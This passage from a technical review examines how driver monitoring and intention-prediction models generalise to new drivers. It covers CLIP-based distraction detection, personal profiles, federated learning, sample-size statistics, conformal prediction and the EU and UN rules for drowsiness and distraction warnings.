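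The results in *Causal-based Time Series Domain Generalization for Vehicle Intention Prediction* (Hu, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2021) fit this explanation, though the domains are stretches of road, not drivers. The models predict from the paths of two vehicles whether one will pass or yield. When trained on two sections of an American roundabout and tested on the third, pooled training averaged 90.5%, adversarial training 90.8% and IRM 91.6%. On a merging road in China, pooled training averaged 73.0%, adversarial training 78.4% and the paper's own method 83.0%.

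The choice of training roads mattered even more. Pooled training on one pair of roundabout sections scored 58.0% on the Chinese road, while training on another pair scored 80.7%. For a carmaker with a limited budget, this suggests first checking which drivers and cars are missing from the recordings.

Pooling data doesn't help if none of it resembles the new domain. Oppelt and colleagues estimated mental workload for 83 people doing a memory test, driving a simulator or playing one of two video games. Models trained on several activities remained reliable on those activities. When the training data didn't include the target activity, performance collapsed in some cases.

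### Starting from a pretrained model

A model can learn what people look like from general images instead of from a few dozen drivers. CLIP, a network trained on about 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, turns an image and a sentence into lists of numbers that are similar when the sentence describes the image. It can classify a picture of a driver without any training on drivers by choosing the closest of several descriptions, such as "drinking water while driving". Hasan and colleagues found that this method was right between 48% and 67% of the time on four collections of driver images, each with eight or ten classes.

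They did better by keeping CLIP fixed and training only a final layer on labelled images of drivers. The table compares this with the best of the ordinary image networks they trained. All the results are for drivers left out of training. With voting, the model combines its answers for all the frames of one event.

| Collection | Drivers | CLIP with a trained final layer | Best ordinary network | Difference in points |
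|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm, single images | 26 | 83.2% | 82.7% | +0.5 |
| SynDD1, single images | 18 | 57.4% | 42.6% | +14.7 |
| SynDD1, with voting | 18 | 70.4% | 47.6% | +22.8 |
| DMD, with voting | 37 | 93.4% | 86.0% | +7.4 |
| SAM-DD, with voting | 42 | 89.1% | 93.0% | −3.8 |

The biggest gains were on the collection with the fewest drivers, and the only loss was on the one with the most. The researchers also cut the State Farm training set from 18 drivers to five by removing all data from 13 of them. The ordinary networks lost accuracy, but the CLIP model did not. This would be expected if CLIP's features already cover much of the variety that the missing drivers would have supplied, but the test set had only three drivers.

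The ordinary networks were pretrained too, on a smaller collection of labelled photographs, so the table compares two kinds of pretraining. Hasan and colleagues also report CLIP's results with the camera view, CLIP version and other settings that worked best, which probably favours CLIP somewhat.

CLIP's features still contain a lot of information about the driver. *Zero-Shot Distracted Driver Detection via Vision Language Models with Double Decoupling* (Miyata, Miyata and Morris, 2026) found that CLIP grouped cabin images more by driver than by behaviour. For one driver, it labelled as safe driving 93.3% of the images that showed texting with the right hand, touching the hair or reaching behind.

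Their remedy has three parts:

1. Average CLIP's features over all of a driver's images and subtract that average from each image, which removes much of what stays the same about the person.
2. Adjust the numbers for the ten descriptions until each list is at right angles to the others, while changing them as little as possible. The originals are so alike that small errors can change the answer.
3. Reword the descriptions to name visible things, for example "holding steering wheel with both hands" for safe driving.

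Accuracy on SAM-DD rose from 66.5% to 75.9%, and the share of distracted images that the model classified as safe driving fell from 32.6% to 10.9%. The parts worked only in combination, and subtracting the average alone lowered accuracy to 52.5%.

On the State Farm dataset, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 54.6%. But Hasan and colleagues had reported 58.2% for plain CLIP on the same dataset, so the wording of the descriptions or the choice of test images may matter as much as the remedy.

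The first step needs unlabelled images of the new driver, so it is a form of adaptation. Miyata and colleagues suggest collecting them automatically at the start of a drive. Nearly all of those images would show safe driving, so subtracting their average could remove the signs of safe driving along with the driver's appearance. The researchers have not yet worked out how many images the method needs or what happens when the driver's appearance changes.

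### Small gains and few drivers

Greer, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Driver Activity Classification Using Generalizable Representations from Vision-Language Models*, show how much a score can depend on who is in the test. They trained a small network on CLIP's features to recognise 16 activities in video of 69 people. They divided the people into seven groups and tested on each group after training on the other six. Accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 75.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If they had tested on only one group of about ten people, their score could have been at either end of that range.

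The two-point gain reported by Li and colleagues is smaller than this standard deviation, but it could still be real, because researchers usually test both models on the same drivers, and a difficult driver lowers both scores. The more relevant measure is how much the gain varies from driver to driver. With 11 drivers, an average gain of two points could mean that everyone gained about two, or that nine drivers gained nothing, one gained 28 points and one lost six. In the second case, leaving out the driver who gained 28 points would make the new method look worse than the old one.

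Repeating the training does not show how a model would perform with other drivers. In *DrowsyDG-Phys*, Wang and colleagues ran every test five times, and the standard deviation of the final model's accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.5 points. But each run on a dataset used the same test people, so this variation comes from the random steps in training. In other studies, accuracy varies much more between training runs. When Hu and colleagues used adversarial training on one pair of roundabout sections, accuracy on the Chinese road averaged 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

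Reporting accuracy for each driver would be more useful than reporting the average more precisely. A method that raised accuracy by two points for 18 of 20 drivers would be more convincing than one that raised the average by four points through large gains for a few drivers.

### What other people's data can't supply

Some new drivers do not produce the signal that the model needs. A model that has learned to use both head and eye movements may cope with a driver who moves only the eyes. But if that driver also wears glasses that block infrared, the camera records neither, and no training method can restore the missing signal. Wang and colleagues tested a milder case by replacing random parts of the DrowsyDG-Phys model's input with zeros. With a quarter of the signal missing, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 54.8%, below the roughly 76% that always answering "drowsy" would have scored on the same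 dataset.

Concept shift is just as difficult, because the same input means different things for different people. In the earlier invented example of drivers who turn their heads by different amounts, the best single threshold misclassifies about 25% of glances for each kind of driver, compared with 11% for separate thresholds. If a training set contained equal numbers of both kinds, VREx would not improve on the single threshold, because the errors are already equal, and GroupDRO would produce the same threshold. MixStyle would add drivers between the two kinds, for whom the same head angle means something different again.

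To choose the right threshold for each driver, the model needs information about that driver, such as how far they usually turn their head. Training that hides the driver's identity tends to remove this information.

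## When does a system need to know the individual driver?

A system needs information about the driver when the same reading calls for different answers for different people. Suppose two people approach a traffic light at 60 km/h as it turns yellow. At 100 metres from the stop line both will stop, and at 15 metres both will drive through, so a model that receives only distance and speed can be right about both. At 55 metres, one stops nine times out of ten and the other drives on nine times out of ten. If the two kinds of driver are equally common, a shared model can't be right more than half the time, because it receives identical inputs for both. With one more fact that distinguishes them, such as how hard each is willing to brake, it can be right 90% of the time.

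This is concept shift, but it affects only part of the range. Knowing the driver, u, improves accuracy only at readings x where P(y|x,u) differs from P(y|x) enough to change the best answer.

A system rarely needs to know who the driver is. For example, a car can correct for narrow eyes by measuring how far the person's eyes are normally open. The options below require progressively more information about the driver.

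| Option | What the car needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Personal baseline | Seconds or minutes of unlabelled readings | The inputs |
| Group | Enough driving to pick one of a few styles | Which ready-made settings the car uses |
| Profile | A record of the person's past behaviour | How a shared network weighs its inputs |
| Fine-tuning | Labelled examples from the person | The network's weights |
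| Federated learning | Labelled examples in many cars, and training on board | The shared weights, and sometimes a personal part |

### Baselines and groups

*MultiMental-IAS* (Gül, Singh and Naik, 2026) tested a correction that needs only the last ten seconds of data. The researchers recorded 23 people in a driving simulator in six states, including stressed, relaxed and drowsy. Some states were partly acted; for example, drowsy drivers blinked slowly and nodded on purpose. A headband measured brain waves and pulse. The researchers subtracted each signal's average over a ten-second window from the signal in that window, then trained networks to identify the state. The table gives macro-F1, and guessing would score about 0.17.

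| Input | Known drivers | New drivers |
|---|---|---|
| The car's motion | 0.524 | 0.408 |
| The car's motion, with raw brain waves and pulse | 0.916 | 0.323 |
| The car's motion, with brain waves and pulse after subtraction | 0.758 | 0.485 |

For new drivers, using the raw body signals was worse than using none, and the subtraction made them useful. For known drivers, the subtraction lowered the score, but much of the information it removed was probably about the recording rather than the driver. The level of the pulse signal depends on how well the sensor touches the skin. Each state had its own recording, and the known-driver test used the last 15% of the same recordings, so a network could identify the state from the sensor's fit. The pulse signal alone scored 0.804 on known drivers and 0.140 on new ones.

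A baseline of this kind corrects only constant differences, but people also change over time. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025), a study of risk alerts in everyday driving, argues that fixed thresholds lead to mistimed alerts, false alarms and misses, and proposes adaptive thresholds.

Assigning a driver to a group requires somewhat more driving from that person. *Cross-Scenario Controller Parameter Transformation from Real-World Driving Data through Flow Matching* (Zink, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) describes cruise controls that sort drivers into a few styles and switch between ready-made settings. A carmaker can thoroughly test three settings before the car goes on sale, but not a million personal ones. Groups are coarse, though. Wei and colleagues point out that two drivers in the same group can behave very differently at the same yellow light, and Rodemerk's sporty, medium and relaxed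 groups improved predictions only at some junctions. In *Trajectory Clustering Aided Personalized Driver Intention Prediction for Intelligent Vehicles*, Yi, Su and colleagues (2018) instead grouped each person's own trips through a junction, which labels that person's habits without anyone watching the recordings.

### A written profile for yellow lights

A profile describes one person. Wei and colleagues build theirs for the yellow-light model VISTA-DZ in three steps:

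1. Software draws all of a driver's recorded approaches on one chart of speed against distance. Colour shows acceleration, and the line style shows whether the driver stopped.
2. A model that reads both images and text receives the chart and six statistics, among them the share of yellow lights at which the driver went through. It writes a description of the person's decisions, aggressiveness, braking and consistency.
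3. A text encoder turns the description into 384 numbers.

The prediction network uses these numbers twice. They first determine which of the 93 moments in the current approach count most. Then they rescale each of the network's 256 features, a technique called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM:

adapted feature = (1 + γ) × feature + β

The network computes γ and β from the profile. In an invented example, one feature measures how firmly the car is slowing, and its value is 0.5 for two drivers on identical approaches. For a cautious driver, γ is 0.4 and β is 0.1, so the feature becomes 0.8, and later layers treat it as a decision to stop. For a driver who often brakes a little and then drives on, γ is −0.6 and β is zero, so the feature becomes 0.2 and the same braking has little effect on later layers.

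On a random split with 193 test approaches, a small network without a profile got 168 right, and a network more than six times as large, also without a profile, got 169. The full model with the profile got 180, or 93.3%. The gain came more from the profile than from the size of the network, but it was 12 approaches in one training run.

Accuracy averaged 90.2% across the 20 drivers, each held out in turn. It was 100% for one driver, between 86% and 96% for 17, and 77% (36 of 47 approaches) and 66% (31 of 47) for the other two. The researchers attribute the lowest score to the driver's habits, since this person stopped and went through about equally often. A profile of such a driver doesn't help predict what they will do in a close case.

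The 90.2% is probably too high an estimate for a new driver, because the profiles seem to come from the test data. The 20 tests together cover all 961 approaches in the simulator collection, and the paper describes no earlier recordings that the researchers could have used for the profiles. For the six people who drove a real car, the researchers state explicitly that they computed the profiles from the available real-world approaches and decisions. One of the six statistics in a profile is the share of yellow lights at which the driver went through, so the profile contains a summary of the answers. If a driver went through at 45 of 50 lights, a model that had only this statistic could always answer "go" and be right 90% of the time.

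Wei and colleagues say that their test is not a true cold start, since it assumes a profile of the new driver. They do not report what a model without a profile scores on the 20 held-out simulator drivers, so the profile's contribution is unknown. Using the existing data, they could write each profile from a driver's first 25 approaches and test on the rest, with and without the profile. This would show how well the model works with a profile based on limited driving, and how much that profile helps.

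The real-car results are mixed. The researchers used a dead-end road in Riverside, California, with a small traffic light inside the car that they switched by hand. The full personalised model got 146 of the 172 real approaches right (85%) when trained on all the simulator data, but 122 (71%) when trained on only the training part of that data. The small network without a profile, also trained on only that part, got 135 right (78%). Such a large drop from a modest cut in training data suggests that the personalised model is unstable when it moves to real cars. Adding real drivers to the simulator data raised its average to 89% on held-out real drivers.

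### Recognising a driver and predicting what they will do

A profile can only help if people drive in a consistent way that the car can measure. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *DriveDNA*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 465 drivers in 115 vehicle models. A device on the windscreen recorded volunteers' everyday driving, and the researchers kept only the 975 hours in which a person, not an automated system, was in control.

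In the main test, a network receives five minutes of driving from someone it was not trained on and must pick out that person's other drives. A trained network that used the car's motion reached an AUC of .935, compared with .707 for simple statistics of speed, braking and following distance. But people differ in their cars and roads as well as their habits, so the researchers ran a second test on pairs of recordings with the same vehicle model, type of driving and speed range, and a similar gap to the car ahead where there was one.

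| What the model used | AUC, any conditions | AUC, matched conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of the driving | .707 | .550 |
| The car's motion, trained network | .935 | .811 |
| Video of the road ahead | .937 | .675 |

The simple statistics had mostly measured circumstances, and under matched conditions they did little better than guessing. The motion network kept much of its accuracy, so people do seem to have personal ways of driving that these controls don't account for.

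The video model had largely learned where people drive. The camera faced the road, and the model's features identified the route 347 times as often as chance. When the researchers compared only drivers of the same vehicle model, the motion network's AUC fell to .887 because it could no longer use differences between cars. The video model's AUC rose to .962, since each person still drove their own roads. The choice of signal also matters for motion data, since the steering wheel angle identified the vehicle model 2.3 times as often as chance, while the curve the car followed did no better than chance.

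Being able to recognise drivers hardly helped to predict their driving. The researchers gave networks five seconds of driving and had them predict acceleration and path curvature over the next one to five seconds, with and without samples of the person's earlier driving. For predictions five seconds ahead, the samples reduced the error by 0.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between training runs. When the researchers used the features that had worked best for recognition, the error grew by 0.2%.

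The samples did improve the predicted range of possible futures, as measured by likelihood (how probable the actual outcome was under the model's prediction). Likelihood improved in every training run, but for only 55% of the new drivers. Wang and colleagues conclude that identity, style and prediction are separate.

The small gain is consistent with the larger one at yellow lights. For most of a drive, the road, the traffic and the last few seconds of motion largely determine the next few, much as everyone stops when a light turns yellow 100 metres ahead. The individual driver matters most in close decisions, which are few in an average over hundreds of hours. The two studies also differ in quality, since DriveDNA took each person's samples from drives it did not test on.

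### A profile that helped one driver and hurt another

Cruise control is a different test because the aim is to match the driver's behaviour. Zink and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Volkswagen, describe each approach to a slower car with two numbers that set how strongly the car responds, one for an error in the gap and one for a difference in speed. They wanted to observe a person in slow approaches and predict the two numbers for fast ones, to avoid recording every driver in every situation.

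They had recordings from more than 170 drivers in ordinary traffic but used only the six with the most approaches, 33 to 83 each. They trained a network to map the distribution of slow-approach settings onto the distribution of fast-approach settings. In some versions, the network also received a driver profile that a second network had extracted from the recordings. They then held out one driver at a time for testing. The table gives the distance between the predicted and real settings for the two drivers they report; lower is better.

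| Method | Driver 5, held out | Driver 4, held out |
|---|---|---|
| The same shift for everyone | 0.93 | 1.46 |
| Trained network, no profile | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Trained network with profile | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Network trained on slow and fast approaches paired by driver, no profile | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The profile improved the prediction for driver 4 and made it worse for driver 5. The researchers suggest that a profile works better when the training data contain similar drivers, which is unlikely with only five people. Even this result is optimistic, because they had trained the profile network on all six drivers, including the one held out. Pairing each training driver's slow approaches with their own fast ones was more reliable, and it requires only slow approaches from the new driver.

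Drivers might not want the car to copy their driving exactly either, since the style they like when the car is driving may differ from their own. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge personalised functions by how closely they imitate manual driving, and seldom ask whether drivers are more satisfied. Learning from how drivers correct the active system would measure their preference more directly.

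### Fine-tuning and federated learning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a shared network on one person's labelled data. Comparing a model trained on one person with a model trained on others shows the most that personal data could add. *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for four men on public motorways, at the wheel of a car with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. A wristband recorded heart rate, skin conductance, temperature and movement, and the models sorted 30-second windows of these recordings into four levels of awareness.

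Models trained on the same person they were tested on were right 92.7% of the time on average, and models trained on the other three people were right 54% of the time. Always choosing a person's most common level would have been right 31% to 36% of the time.

The gap of nearly 39 points probably exaggerates the benefit of personal data. Each 30-second window began three seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 27 seconds of data. The researchers assigned windows to training and test sets at random, so about 91% of test windows had an immediate neighbour in the training set. The 54% does not have this problem, but it comes from training on only three people. Adding other drivers' data to a person's own lowered accuracy by roughly 4 to 11 points. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people's signals conflict, but a model trained on more varied data would also be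 worse at copying from neighbouring windows.

They did not test fine-tuning, which would start from the shared model and gradually add the person's data. They recommend it as the next step, with the shared model protecting the driver in the meantime.

When each car fine-tunes its own model, a driver's data improves the model only for that driver. In federated learning, the carmaker sends the current model to the cars, each car trains it on its own data, and the cars return only the changes to the weights. A server averages the changes and sends out the new model. When the same reading means different things for different drivers, their changes conflict, and the averaged model may not work well for any of them.

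Personalised versions therefore keep something separate for each driver. *FedPRM* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fits a version of the model to each driver's local data and reports an F1 of 95.2% on Brain4Cars. This is presumably a score for known drivers, since every driver supplies training data. *FedADAS* (Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues, 2026) lets each car use its own network design to recognise yawning. The cars share only their networks' scores on a common public set of images, and each learns from the others' scores. In tests with up to 115 simulated cars or other devices, this cut the data sent by a factor of up to 9,974 compared with ordinary federated learning.

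Keeping the recordings in the car does not by itself make the method private, because the weight changes the cars send can reveal something about the data behind them. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026) adds random noise and encrypts part of what the cars send. In its test, each simulated participant had images of three to five drivers, so the test resembles a small fleet more than a family car.

### Bad habits and the wrong driver

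Personalisation can make a system treat a dangerous habit as normal. Suppose a car warns drivers when they look away from the road for longer than their own average glance plus two standard deviations. A driver whose glances average 0.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4, would get a warning after 1.6 seconds, or 44 metres at 100 km/h. A driver who reads messages at the wheel, and whose glances average two seconds with a standard deviation of one, would get it only after four seconds, or 111 metres, despite needing it more.

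Baselines for drowsiness can fail in the same way. Gao and Lv's method subtracts a baseline taken from the first minute of the drive, which works when the driver's sleepiness changes afterwards. If a night-shift worker starts the car exhausted and stays exhausted, the method finds no change and so has no basis for a warning.

Learning from the driver's reactions could also silence warnings that the driver needs. Corrections are good evidence of how large a gap someone prefers but poor evidence about drowsiness, because many drivers underestimate how drowsy they are, as the AAA Foundation's simulator study found. A system that treats every dismissed alert as a false alarm would warn these drivers less often.

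Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, built a safeguard into the learning itself. Their system learns from a person's driving where in the lane they like to be and how far ahead they seem to aim. The researchers first discard any demonstration that breaks a safety limit. They then simulate the car with each candidate setting and penalise settings that bring it too close to the edge of the lane:

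penalty = ((c₀ − c) / c₀)², when the clearance c is less than the warning distance c₀

If c₀ were 40 centimetres, a closest clearance of 30 centimetres would add about 0.06, one of 10 centimetres would add 0.56, and touching the line would add 1. With the penalty, the car kept more clearance, and its path matched the driver's almost as closely as before. The test had only two drivers, both in a simulator, so it shows that this is possible but not how common it would be. The penalty also works because lane clearance is easy to measure, and nobody has an equally simple measure for falling asleep.

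A personal model also has to match the person at the wheel. In the wristband study, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues tested each man's model on the other three. Accuracy ranged from 41% to 64% and averaged 52%, far below that of each man's own model but only about two points below the model trained on several other people. In this small study, loading the wrong person's model was about as bad as having no personal model. The greater danger is that the car would rely on the wrong model more than on a shared one, for instance by suppressing alerts that the shared model would have given.

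The car could try to recognise people from their driving, but not very reliably. With five minutes of earlier driving, the best network by Wang and colleagues had an equal error rate of 12.7%. At the threshold that gives this rate, it would mistake a stranger for the owner about one time in eight, and reject the owner just as often. The European Commission's ban on identifying the driver probably also rules this out for distraction warnings, because it covers behavioural characteristics as well as the face. If the car measures a new baseline on every trip, it doesn't need to know who is driving.

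Fleet operators have different interests, such as linking driving data to the right employee. Biometric Update's *New EU vehicle safety rules create tailwind for biometric driver monitoring* describes a Spanish start-up, Mettis AI, that does this with facial recognition. Even data without faces or coordinates can expose someone's routine. In the DriveDNA recordings, features learned from the car's motion alone identified the route 197 times as often as chance. The data agreement for the video therefore bans attempts to identify people, and Wang and colleagues say they do not intend the data to be used to score people for insurance, employment or law enforcement.

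### Adding warnings without removing any

One way to limit these dangers is to let personal adaptation add warnings but never remove them. The car then warns whenever either the shared rule or the personal rule is triggered. Suppose the shared rule misses 30% of dangerous glances, the personal rule misses 20%, and each gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. Together they miss at most 20%. If someone borrows the car and the personal rule becomes useless, they still miss no more than 30%. However, the combined false-alarm rate is between 5% and 10%, and it can never fall below the shared rule's 5%.

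The rule therefore doesn't help drivers with narrow eyes, whose problem is too many alarms. It could even make other drivers less safe if the extra alarms lead them to switch the system off, as some of the Subaru owners did. None of the studies described above compared an add-only system with one that can also relax its warnings, so the size of this effect is unknown.

European law comes close to the add-only rule for distraction. The European Commission requires a warning within 3.5 or 6 seconds, depending on speed, and lets carmakers add warnings based on other evidence about the driver. In the example of the driver who reads messages, the car would have to warn after 3.5 seconds whatever it had learned. But when something about the driver, the car or the surroundings interferes with the system, within limits that the carmaker has declared, the warning may come up to 1.5 seconds later.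 At 100 km/h the car travels another 42 metres in that time, and the delay could affect some of the drivers the camera already reads badly. Drivers may also turn off the distraction system or its warnings, although it comes back on the next time they start the car.

The European Commission's drowsiness rules require a warning when the driver reaches level 8 on the Karolinska scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") and allow one at level 7. They set no limit on any particular signal, and they let the system calibrate itself to the driver. A carmaker can therefore lower the eye-opening cut-off for someone with narrow eyes to remove false alarms, as long as the car still warns that person at level 8. A draft United Nations regulation follows the same rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

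This arrangement seems better than a strict add-only rule, because it lets the car adjust how it estimates a driver's sleepiness without changing how sleepy the driver may become before it warns them. But it is harder to enforce. An inspector can check with a stopwatch whether a car warns after 3.5 seconds, but checking that it still warns a particular driver at level 8 after calibration would require watching that driver get sleepy.

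## What must a test show before a system can be called subject-independent?

A system is subject-independent if it works for people who supplied no labelled data. A good average score on held-out drivers is the minimum evidence for this. But the score may be too high because the developers chose settings that happened to suit those drivers, and it may hold only for one car and a dozen volunteers.

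### Conditions for a valid test

No part of the system should be trained on data from the test drivers, because subject leakage can occur through a minor component, such as the profile network of Zink and colleagues. Developers who combine several datasets also have to check that the same volunteer doesn't appear in two of them.

The developers also need to finalize the features, scaling and every setting before they see the test drivers' results. Suppose they try ten equally good settings, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of two points. If the chance errors are unrelated, the best of the ten scores will be about three points too high on average. Stopping training at the best test score, as with DrowsyDG-Phys, also inflates the score.

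Adding a third group of people avoids the problem. Florez-Zela used data from six people, separate from the training and test drivers, to decide when to stop training. He also kept the cut-off between open and closed eyes at 0.5 instead of tuning it.

Labels need the same care when researchers calculate them from data. Mamat and colleagues measured visual load by weighting several eye-movement statistics, using weights calculated only from the training drivers. If they had calculated the weights from all 33 people, the test drivers would have influenced the labels that the model learned from.

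Scaling a test driver's readings can introduce information that a car would not have yet. If researchers subtract the driver's average over a whole drive from each reading, they use data from the end of the drive to judge its beginning.

A test on new drivers should also use new drives and, ideally, new cars. All 33 people in the study by Mamat and colleagues drove the same car on the same route, in clear weather on weekdays between 9:00 and 17:00, after enough sleep. The results apply to new drivers in those conditions, but not necessarily at night or in another car. Because the type of road predicts part of the visual load, a model that had only learned to recognise a motorway could look useful. The researchers therefore compared their model with one that used only road type, and the car's movements added 0.042 to the AUC (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.078).

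Developers should report each driver's result and the number of events behind it. An average hides people like the driver for whom VISTA-DZ was right only 66% of the time. The lowest score in any group is partly bad luck, but researchers can calculate how much. If VISTA-DZ were truly 90% accurate for everyone, with about 48 approaches per driver, the lowest of 20 scores would typically be about 82%, so luck alone can't explain the 66%.

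A test must report misses and false alarms separately for each group of drivers. In the ALFIE audit, one model missed drowsy women twice as often as drowsy men, and its overall accuracy did not show this.

Finally, the developers should state what data from the new driver the system used. A system that adjusts to a driver using a week of unlabelled driving can still be subject-independent, but its score doesn't show how well it would work for someone who has just collected a hire car. The optional description of driving style that Mamat and colleagues gave their model presumably came from the held-out person's own driving. If a system needs ten minutes to adjust, its developers should report a separate score for those minutes, since some people are already exhausted when they set off.

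### How many drivers are enough?

Suppose a system fails a share p of all drivers. The chance that it works for all n randomly chosen test drivers is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a perfect result would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would give such a result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 drivers, this is roughly 3/n.

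| Test drivers, with no failures | Share of people the system could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The limit rises to 22% if the system fails one of the 20 drivers in the test, and to 28% if it fails two.

One clear failure in a small test is enough to show that a system doesn't work for everybody, but such a test can easily miss a problem. If a system fails for one person in ten, a test with four drivers has only a 34% chance of including any of them.

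Extra hours from the same drivers don't lower the limit, because n counts people. The hundredth hour from someone whose eyes the camera reads well is evidence only about that person. Mamat and colleagues had 24,437 windows of driving from 33 drivers. If each window were treated as a separate driver, a perfect result would appear to limit failures to about 0.01% of people. With 33 drivers, the limit is about 9%. Both Mamat and colleagues and Florez-Zela avoided this mistake by calculating confidence intervals from whole drivers.

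More hours do give a better estimate for each person, which a developer needs because the first step is to decide whether the system works for a given driver. The same formula applies. If the system catches all ten of a driver's drowsy episodes, it could still miss 26% of that driver's episodes in the long run. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%, the developer would need 59 episodes from that driver, all caught. For 300 drivers, that would be 17,700 labeled episodes. In practice, developers have to accept a looser standard for each person or use events that are easier to collect, such as glances.

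A test needs enough drivers from each group to estimate how often the system fails for that group. Among 300 random drivers, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have about 15 members. Even if the system worked for all 15, it could still fail for up to 18% of that group in the wider population. To lower that limit to 5% for each of six groups, a carmaker would need to test 59 people from each, or 354 in total, and the system would have to work for all of them.

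The formula also assumes that the test drivers are a random sample of the people who will use the system. Mamat and colleagues recruited drivers aged 24 to 50. Testing 300 people in that age range would provide no direct evidence about drivers aged 75.

### When the car can't read the driver

Any system will be unreliable for some people. It should detect when this happens, withhold its prediction, tell the driver, and rely on other signals. Many models give an answer anyway. For example, the manoeuvre model by Tonutti and colleagues outputs "straight on" when its confidence is low.

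A missing signal is the easiest problem to detect, since the software can check whether it has found any eyes in the picture, but a poor picture is harder to detect. Florez-Zela tested his six eye models on 21 versions of his images, which he had darkened, brightened, blurred or covered with noise. He had decided in advance that a usable model must recognise at least half of the blinks and half of the open eyes in every version, and none did. Only two could process 30 pairs of eyes a second on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry. He therefore selected no model, and argues that developers should always have that option. A car that uses such a model needs some way to detect when the picture is too poor.

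One way to detect unfamiliar input is to compare the network's internal features for a new clip with those for the training clips, and reject the new clip if it lies further away than, say, 99% of them. Another is to train several networks separately and check whether their predictions differ. A single network's confidence is less reliable, because it can be very high for an input unlike any in the training data.

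None of these methods detects every kind of difference between drivers. A narrow open eye can look the same on camera as another person's drooping eye, which is common in the training data, so it doesn't seem unfamiliar. Comparing signals can help. If the camera system detects closed eyes for 20 minutes while the driver steers normally, the camera system must be wrong.

Developers also have to report how often the system withholds its judgement, broken down by driver. If it does so for 10% of driving time, that could mean a few minutes for everyone or the whole journey for one driver in ten. A system can reach very high accuracy by never judging drivers who are hard to classify. A fair test would count a driver who gets no monitoring as a failure, even if the system was right to withhold its judgement.

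Conformal prediction is a way to decide when to withhold an answer. It works in three steps:

1. The developers take labelled clips of people who were not in the training data. For each clip, they note one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, so a high score means a bad mistake.
2. They choose a target, such as being right 90% of the time. With 99 clips, they take the 90th smallest score. In an invented example, this is 0.7.
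3. For each new clip, the system keeps every answer whose score would be 0.7 or less, meaning every answer to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.3.

If the network gives "drowsy" 0.8 and "alert" 0.2, the system keeps only "drowsy". If the network gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the system keeps both and reports the result as undecided. The answers it keeps include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the network is. With a poor network, the system keeps both answers more often. The guarantee requires only that the new clip be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the clips is equally likely.

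The guarantee applies only to the average across drivers, so a system could reach 90% coverage with 95% for nine drivers in ten and 45% for the tenth. It also doesn't apply separately to each kind of event. If drivers are drowsy in 2% of clips, the system could leave out the correct answer for every drowsy clip and still reach the target by including it for about 92% of the alert ones. Developers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for drowsy clips.

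Clips from one person resemble each other, so clips from a new driver are not exchangeable with clips from people the developers already have. The developers can instead treat each driver as a single data point, for example by using that driver's worst score. A 95% guarantee for the next driver then requires at least 19 people, and a 99% guarantee at least 99. These guarantees apply only to a driver picked at random. A guarantee for one particular person would require labelled data from that person, which a car rarely has for drowsiness.

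When the system withholds its judgement, it has to tell the driver, who may otherwise take silence as a sign that all is well. It can then fall back on another signal, such as lane position or steering, which still works when the driver wears sunglasses. TRL, a British transport research company, reports in *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* that the first fatigue monitor in a production car was a Volvo system that used a forward-facing camera to follow the car's position in its lane.

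### What the rules require

To sell a new car in the European Union, carmakers have to meet its rules. The rules for drowsiness warnings began to apply in July 2022. Those for distraction warnings followed on 7 July 2024 and have covered all new vehicles since 7 July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows European legislation. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has its own requirements, which carmakers need to meet only to score points.

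| Requirements | Drivers in the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| EU drowsiness warning (2021/1341) | At least ten, none involved in development | Average of more than 40% of drowsy events caught, or a lower limit above 20% |
| EU distraction warning (2023/2590) | At least one in the official test; no minimum for the carmaker's own tests | A warning for every gaze point, within three attempts |
| UN Regulation 171 (2024 text) | No number in the monitoring requirements | Warnings by fixed times |
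| Euro NCAP (2026) | Set ranges of age, height, skin type and eyelid opening | Points for each type of glance or driver state |

#### Drowsiness warnings

The European Commission exempts vehicles that can't go faster than 70 km/h, on the grounds that drowsiness mostly develops on long drives at a steady speed. For other vehicles, the carmaker runs the main test itself, in a simulator or on the road. The test needs at least ten participants, and each must become drowsy enough to produce at least one event that the system should detect. The carmaker calculates the share of events detected for each participant, then averages these shares. The average must be above 40%, or at least 35% for a test on an open road.

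Suppose ten people each have one drowsy event on an open road. A system passes even if it warns only four of them. That result is weak evidence of how well it would work for other people, because its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The carmaker can instead show that the lower end of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. The European Commission explains this as 95% of participants having a sensitivity above 20%, and prefers this option because it is meant to make systems equally effective for all drivers. But a carmaker can still use the average instead. Even under the preferred option, a system could miss nearly four out of five events for some people. The calculation also assumes that participants' scores follow a bell curve, and scores of 0% and 100% from ten people do not follow one.

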